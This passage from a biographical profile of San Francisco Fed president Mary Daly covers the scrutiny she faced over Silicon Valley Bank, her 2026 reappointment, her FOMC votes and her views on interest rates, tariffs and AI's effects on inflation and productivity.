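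Daly usually spoke in public soon after each FOMC meeting, but that March she stayed out of view and canceled an appearance at her own Bank's conference. A spokesperson attributed the cancellation to a scheduling conflict. She gave her fullest reply in July at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where she said that supervisory decisions rested "solely" with the Board of Governors and Barr, but that "we all own the outcomes." She also rejected the criticism over Becker in American Banker's *Fed's Daly*, saying that directors never discuss supervision at their meetings. She accepted that the process had been too slow, and Banking Dive quotes her as saying that "the bias has to be to raise issues."

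Her account of who makes the decisions is too simple. The Board controlled regulation and enforcement, but San Francisco's staff examined the bank and had delegated authority to rate it. Mehran's defense has a similar weakness, since the San Francisco Fed's official biography of Daly says she oversees the Bank's operations, "including supervision and regulation of financial institutions." She was accountable for the staff who did this work, even if the Board had the final say on much of it.

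There is much less evidence about what Daly personally knew or did. In December 2022 the SVB team wrote a memo warning that the bank's liquidity was its greatest exposure in a recession. The Federal Reserve's review lists the recipients as a Board official and three senior supervisors in San Francisco. Daly is not on the list, though someone may have told her about the memo. The inspector general made no finding about her conduct, but that does not clear her, because its report states that it was not an investigation. The Federal Reserve's review found no evidence of unethical behavior by supervisors.

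Further findings may come from an outside review. Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, complained in the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023) that the internal reviews had not reached entirely consistent conclusions. She later commissioned an outside review as vice chair for supervision, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). In June 2026 a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) questioned the independence of the firm she had hired, Starling Trust Sciences, and linked it to Randal Quarles, who had designed the looser rules of 2019 as vice chair. According to a later Senate Banking Committee (2026) letter, the firm asked for more time and new terms that July. The dispute matters for the San Francisco Fed's reputation because a review that put less weight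 on the Board's rules would probably put more on the people who applied them.

### Reappointment and the limit on her tenure

In December 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that Daly would serve another five-year term from March 1, 2026. Each Reserve Bank's directors had spent a year assessing their president's work in the district, management of the Bank and contribution to the wider system. Bankers on the boards again had no part in the decision, a restriction the New York Fed (2025) describes. The governors then unanimously approved 11 of the 12 presidents; the twelfth, Raphael Bostic of Atlanta, was stepping down.

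Such approvals are normally routine, according to the Associated Press article *Federal Reserve unanimously approves reappointment of regional bank presidents* (2025), so this one is little evidence of how the governors judged Daly's part in the SVB failure. It drew attention because President Trump was demanding steeper rate cuts, and Fortune (2025) reported that the early announcement eased fears for the Fed's independence. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested that the Board reject any president who had not lived in the district for the past three years, according to Banking Dive. That rule would hardly have affected Daly, who had worked in San Francisco since 1996.

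Her new term runs to the end of February 2031, but she will probably have to leave sooner. Federal Reserve policy normally requires Reserve Bank presidents to retire at 65, though directors may let someone first appointed after turning 55 serve for up to ten years. Daly was 55 when she took office and will turn 65 by March 2028. If the directors allow it, she could stay until the autumn of that year.

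## Her part in setting interest rates, 2018 to 2026

Daly has attended FOMC meetings since she became president. The Committee sets a target range for the federal funds rate, the interest rate banks charge one another for overnight loans. When it raises the range, mortgages and business loans tend to cost more, people and firms spend less, and inflation eventually slows. When it lowers the range, the opposite happens.

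### Her votes

Daly cast her first vote on November 8, 2018, when the Federal Reserve (2018) kept its target range for interest rates at 2 to 2.25 percent. She cast her second on December 19, when the Federal Reserve (2018) announced a unanimous quarter-point increase. The San Francisco Fed's turn to vote then ended, and she attended the next meeting as neither a voter nor an alternate, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2019).

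As an alternate, Daly voted in November 2020 in place of Neel Kashkari of Minneapolis, who was absent. PBS's *Federal Reserve keeps interest rate at record low* describes the 10–0 vote. She had her own vote in 2021 and 2024.

| Meetings | Decision | Daly's vote |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Hold at 2–2.25% | For |
| December 2018 | Raise to 2.25–2.5% | For |
| November 2020 | Hold at 0–0.25% | For, as alternate |
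| All eight in 2021 | Hold at 0–0.25% | For |
| January to July 2024 | Hold at 5.25–5.5% | For |
| September to December 2024 | Three cuts, to 4.25–4.5% | For |

She has never dissented, but her votes do not show how strongly she agreed, and she had no vote during the steep rate increases of 2022–23 or the cuts of 2025. Her speeches and interviews are a better guide to her views.

### The rise of December 2018

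The Fed raised rates gradually through 2018 as unemployment fell and inflation reached its 2 percent target. That July, Daly called the economic outlook "surprisingly bright" and saw few signs of runaway wage growth. But she opposed holding rates steady in the hope of drawing more people into work. She said the Fed could not let the economy "run wild," Saphir reported when the directors chose her as president.

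Daly gave the usual reasons for not running the economy too hot, inflation and financial instability, and added one of her own. Plentiful jobs might tempt young people to start work instead of staying in education, leaving them less resilient in the next downturn. The argument fits her estimate of what a college degree is worth. But a strong labor market also helps disadvantaged workers, the subject of *Okun Revisited*, which she and her co-authors published the following year. Daly wanted to keep the expansion going, and she also warned against running the economy too cool.

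Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, explained the December decision in similar terms. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Powell’s Press Conference* (2018), he described strong growth and unemployment near record lows, but also "crosscurrents" that had appeared since September. The ABA Banking Journal reported that, according to the minutes, the Committee expected to need only a limited number of further rises and thought it could be patient.

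The Committee held rates for the first half of 2019 and then cut them three times. Unemployment fell to 3.5 percent, the lowest in half a century, while inflation stayed below 2 percent. The overheating Daly had warned about did not happen. The earlier rate rises may have helped prevent it, but the economy evidently had more room to grow than the Committee had thought.

### Patience in 2021 and the rises of 2022–23

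Inflation climbed through 2021, and by December consumer prices were 7 percent higher than a year earlier. In a speech in San Francisco that November, Daly argued for patience. The pandemic had disrupted production and shifted spending from services to goods, and she expected both effects to fade. She argued that higher interest rates would do little to repair supply chains and, because rates work with a long delay, might eliminate jobs after the problem had passed.

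Central bankers call this "looking through" a supply shock. The reasoning is sound if the shock is short, but this one lasted longer than she expected, and strong demand also pushed up prices. Inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022, the highest in about 40 years. Daly was not alone in this misjudgment, since every FOMC vote in 2021 was unanimous.

Between March 2022 and July 2023 the Committee raised the range from near zero to 5.25–5.5 percent. Daly supported the increases and said in August 2022 that the Fed was far from done. In a speech in Orange County that November, she warned against doing too much as well as too little. She pointed out that financial markets were behaving as if the policy rate were about 6 percent, when it was still below 4. Borrowing costs had already risen because investors expected further increases.

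In March 2023, at Princeton, she said that rates would probably have to go higher and stay there longer. Silicon Valley Bank failed within a week. The Fed kept raising rates, in smaller steps. By mid-2023 inflation had fallen to about 3 percent, and unemployment was still below 4 percent. Daly's reading of 2021 had been partly right, because supply did recover, but too late to justify a year of near-zero rates.

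### The cuts of 2024 and 2025

In June 2024, again in San Francisco, Daly said inflation was no longer the only risk and explained why she was becoming more concerned about jobs. Employers had so far responded to weaker demand mostly by advertising fewer vacancies. Vacancies were now closer to normal, so a further slowdown was more likely to raise unemployment. She based this reasoning on the Beveridge curve, which she had studied after the 2007–09 recession.

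She nevertheless voted to hold rates in July, as the statement printed by Newsday shows. In September she voted with the majority to cut by half a point, while Michelle Bowman dissented, preferring a quarter point, according to the text published by investingLive. When the Committee made its third cut in a row in December, it judged the risks to employment and inflation to be roughly in balance (Federal Reserve, 2024).

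Daly had no vote in 2025 but argued publicly for lower rates. That August she wrote on LinkedIn that tariffs would probably raise prices only once, and that the Fed would endanger the labor market if it waited to be certain. The Fed cut rates by a quarter point in September, citing greater risks to employment (Federal Reserve, 2025). Two more cuts brought the range to 3.5–3.75 percent by the end of the year.

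She was more right about jobs than about prices. Unemployment averaged about 4.4 percent in the second half of 2025 and had fallen to 4.1 percent by the following summer, according to figures in the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September. The cuts may have contributed. But the Fed's staff still listed past tariff increases among the main reasons inflation was higher than a year earlier. A one-time rise in prices can take a long time to spread through the economy, and meanwhile it is hard to distinguish from lasting inflation.

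### The rise of September 2026

Earlier in 2026, Daly considered policy "slightly restrictive," according to Newsquawk's *Fed's Daly (2027 Voter) says main take away from FOMC*. She thought that policy would push inflation down if the US war in Iran ended, and she did not see the labor market as a source of inflation.

Kevin Warsh chaired his first FOMC meeting in June. Everyone on the Committee accepted holding rates, but they disagreed about what should come next (Axios, *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path*, 2026). Some saw continuing price pressure from the construction of AI data centers, while others expected cheaper energy to bring inflation down. In July the Committee held rates again, with three members dissenting in favor of a rise (Federal Reserve, 2026). Daly was that year's alternate for one of the dissenters, Kashkari, according to the January minutes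 (Federal Reserve, 2026). In August she said it was important to return inflation to 2 percent, but she did not call for a rise (Reuters, *Fed's Daly tells Bloomberg*, 2026).

On September 16 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced a 12–0 decision to raise the range to 3.75–4 percent. This was the first increase since July 2023, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). Inflation had been above target for more than five years. It was about 3.6 percent, and 3.2 percent without food and energy, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). Warsh said that with unemployment low, the Committee's main concern was prices. He also said he would be hard-pressed to call financial conditions restrictive. Daly had assessed them differently earlier in the year.

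Daly had no vote but backed the decision. She told Brown and Irwin (2026), in *SF Fed president*, an Axios interview published on October 6, that it was "completely necessary" because the risks to inflation had gone up. She named three shocks: tariffs, oil prices and AI. If they faded as such shocks usually do, the Fed might not need to raise rates again, an outcome to which she still gave some probability. It might have to raise them again if the shocks lasted longer than forecast, or if one came on top of another, such as a second round of tariffs.

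Daly applied a stricter test in 2026 than in 2021, when she treated inflation caused by supply problems as a reason to wait. In 2026 she also asked how long each shock would last and whether several together could make inflation self-sustaining.

She soon leaned further toward raising rates, as Reuters reported on October 15 in *Fed's Daly says rate hikes likely needed, but not urgently* (2026). The Committee held rates steady later that month. Consumer prices excluding food and energy rose by 0.3 percent in October, for the third month in a row, which is an annual rate of more than 3.6 percent.

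On November 13, in Las Vegas, Daly said the Fed would "in all likelihood" have to raise rates. Reuters' *Fed likely to need to raise rates amid worsening inflation* (2026) reports that she was particularly worried about services other than housing, where inflation tends to persist. Businesses paying more for energy and computer equipment had so far accepted lower profits, but they told her they were running out of room to do so. Consumer spending had been surprisingly resilient, though she was starting to hear in Nevada and other states that consumers might be "running out of gas." If they cut back, firms would find it harder to pass on their costs, and there would be less need for higher rates.

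Wages were not behind this inflation. Average hourly earnings rose 3.1 percent in the year to August, less than prices did. The journalist Liezel Once (2026) reported in *Fed's Daly signals more rate hikes* that Daly warned workers were on a treadmill, with pay failing to keep up. In Daly's model of frozen wages, hiring becomes easier when prices rise faster than pay, but workers had little to gain from that with unemployment at 4.1 percent.

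### AI, prices and productivity

Daly spoke about AI and inflation several times in 2026, and her emphasis changed. On June 4 she said that AI could lower inflation over five to ten years, but that this was "not a pressing issue" for monetary policy, which works on a 12-month horizon. She did not think AI was behind the current rise in inflation (Saphir, 2026, *Fed's Daly says AI is not for now driving inflation*). She blamed tariffs and, since the start of the Iran war, energy and food.

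By October she was counting AI among the shocks. Data centers need many chips, and she told Brown and Irwin that demand could spread from the most advanced ones to those used in cars and appliances before supply caught up. In a similar shortage after the pandemic, carmakers could not finish vehicles and prices rose. Her evidence came from companies in her district, which includes Silicon Valley. Some were seeking contracts for future deliveries of memory chips, although such chips lose value quickly and buyers usually have little reason to commit early. Others were redesigning products to use fewer chips.

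The Fed normally expects a supply shock to fade within one to three years. Daly thought relief from this one was "probably further out." Her evidence shows that firms were worried about a shortage, not that one would occur. But firms that order early to protect themselves add to demand, which can help cause a shortage.

Higher interest rates also work poorly against this kind of inflation. The biggest spenders on AI are the "hyperscalers," the companies that run the largest data centers, and Daly said they "aren't very interest rate-sensitive," though she expected that to change somewhat as they borrowed more. Other companies investing in AI do respond to borrowing costs, so she thought raising rates would still help contain inflation. But if the hyperscalers keep spending, households and smaller firms have to cut back more to achieve the same fall in inflation.

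Daly gave her fullest account on November 12 at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, where she discussed AI's effects on growth, productivity, inflation and the labor market (Daly, 2026, *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum*). She was emphatic that the United States was in a "technology-driven growth boom" but was more careful about productivity. She showed a ten-year average of growth in output per hour going back more than a century. Electrification had raised it a great deal and the internet somewhat less. Enthusiasts had predicted that AI would do more than electrification, but Daly said that "right now it doesn't look quite there." A ten-year average is slow to show a recent change, so a large gain could already have begun without being visible in her chart.

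In the same talk, she said AI was not yet having an outsized effect on inflation or jobs but could well have one within a few years, particularly if it raised productivity as she expected (Reuters, 2026). She still had a "bias" toward further rate rises but saw no need to hurry. Bond yields had risen, which makes borrowing more expensive even if the Fed does nothing, and she said this gave the Committee more time. She had made much the same point about markets in 2022. The AI boom may have contributed to the higher yields. According to the Fed's September minutes, market commentators cited heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure as one of several reasons for an earlier rise in yields.

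Most of these statements are consistent with one another because they refer to different periods. AI can raise prices while companies compete for chips, and lower them later if it allows workers to produce more. The Fed has little reason to act now on a distant fall in inflation, but it does have reason to act on a price rise that has begun and may last for years. She was most concerned about services, so her case for further rate rises in November did not depend mainly on AI.

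Different time horizons do not fully explain Daly's statements about AI and inflation. In June she said AI was not contributing to the rise in inflation, but in October she listed it among the shocks the economy had already experienced. She appears to have changed her mind, and she had some reason to, since by September the Fed's staff also attributed part of the increase in inflation to technology-related consumer goods whose prices had risen with the AI buildout. In November she took a position between the two, judging the effect real but not outsized. She has been less clear about what the Fed should do if the chip shortage and the productivity gains arrive at the same time.

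### The case for lower rates

Warsh, by contrast, has argued that AI could make the economy so much more efficient that it could grow faster without worsening inflation, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. In that case the Fed could lower interest rates. If workers produce more per hour, firms can raise pay without raising prices, and a central bank that treats rapid growth as a warning of inflation will hold the economy back unnecessarily.

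Daly accepts part of this. At Stanford she said that the current inflation problem was no reason to "completely ignore" productivity growth or its power to lower inflation. She differs on timing. Companies have to build data centers and buy chips before they see most of the gains, so AI adds to demand first. People who expect to be richer may also spend more in advance. Expected gains can therefore require higher rates for a time, even if Warsh is right about the long run.

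Daly and Warsh were closer in practice than this suggests. Warsh voted for the September rate rise. On November 16 he opened a joint conference of the Board and Daly's Reserve Bank on AI and productivity, announced in the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026). He spent more time there than he had before on AI's dangers, including job losses and a fall in share prices. He did not mention AI's effect on inflation, though many of his colleagues blamed data centers for rising prices.

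### Speaking about rates under Warsh

Warsh has also changed how the Fed communicates. "I'm not in the forward guidance business," he said in September, meaning he would not tell the public in advance where rates were likely to go. Daly discussed the change with the economist Steven Davis in the Hoover Institution's *The Fed’s New Communications Regime* (2026), recorded on October 7. Other remarks suggest she can work with less guidance. Earlier in the year she said the wording of an FOMC statement mattered less than what the Committee did. In November she said she felt markets understood how the Fed responds to economic conditions.

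Daly avoids saying when rates should rise or by how much, but she does say which way she leans and what would change her mind. When she tells an audience that her "bias" is toward further tightening, she is still giving a kind of forward guidance, though it is less specific than a forecast of the next decision.

The next FOMC meeting is on December 8–9, 2026. When Daly spoke in Las Vegas, investors were betting heavily on a quarter-point rise at that meeting and another in January. She had said she would settle her view in discussion with her colleagues. She will take part in the December meeting but will vote only if Kashkari is absent.
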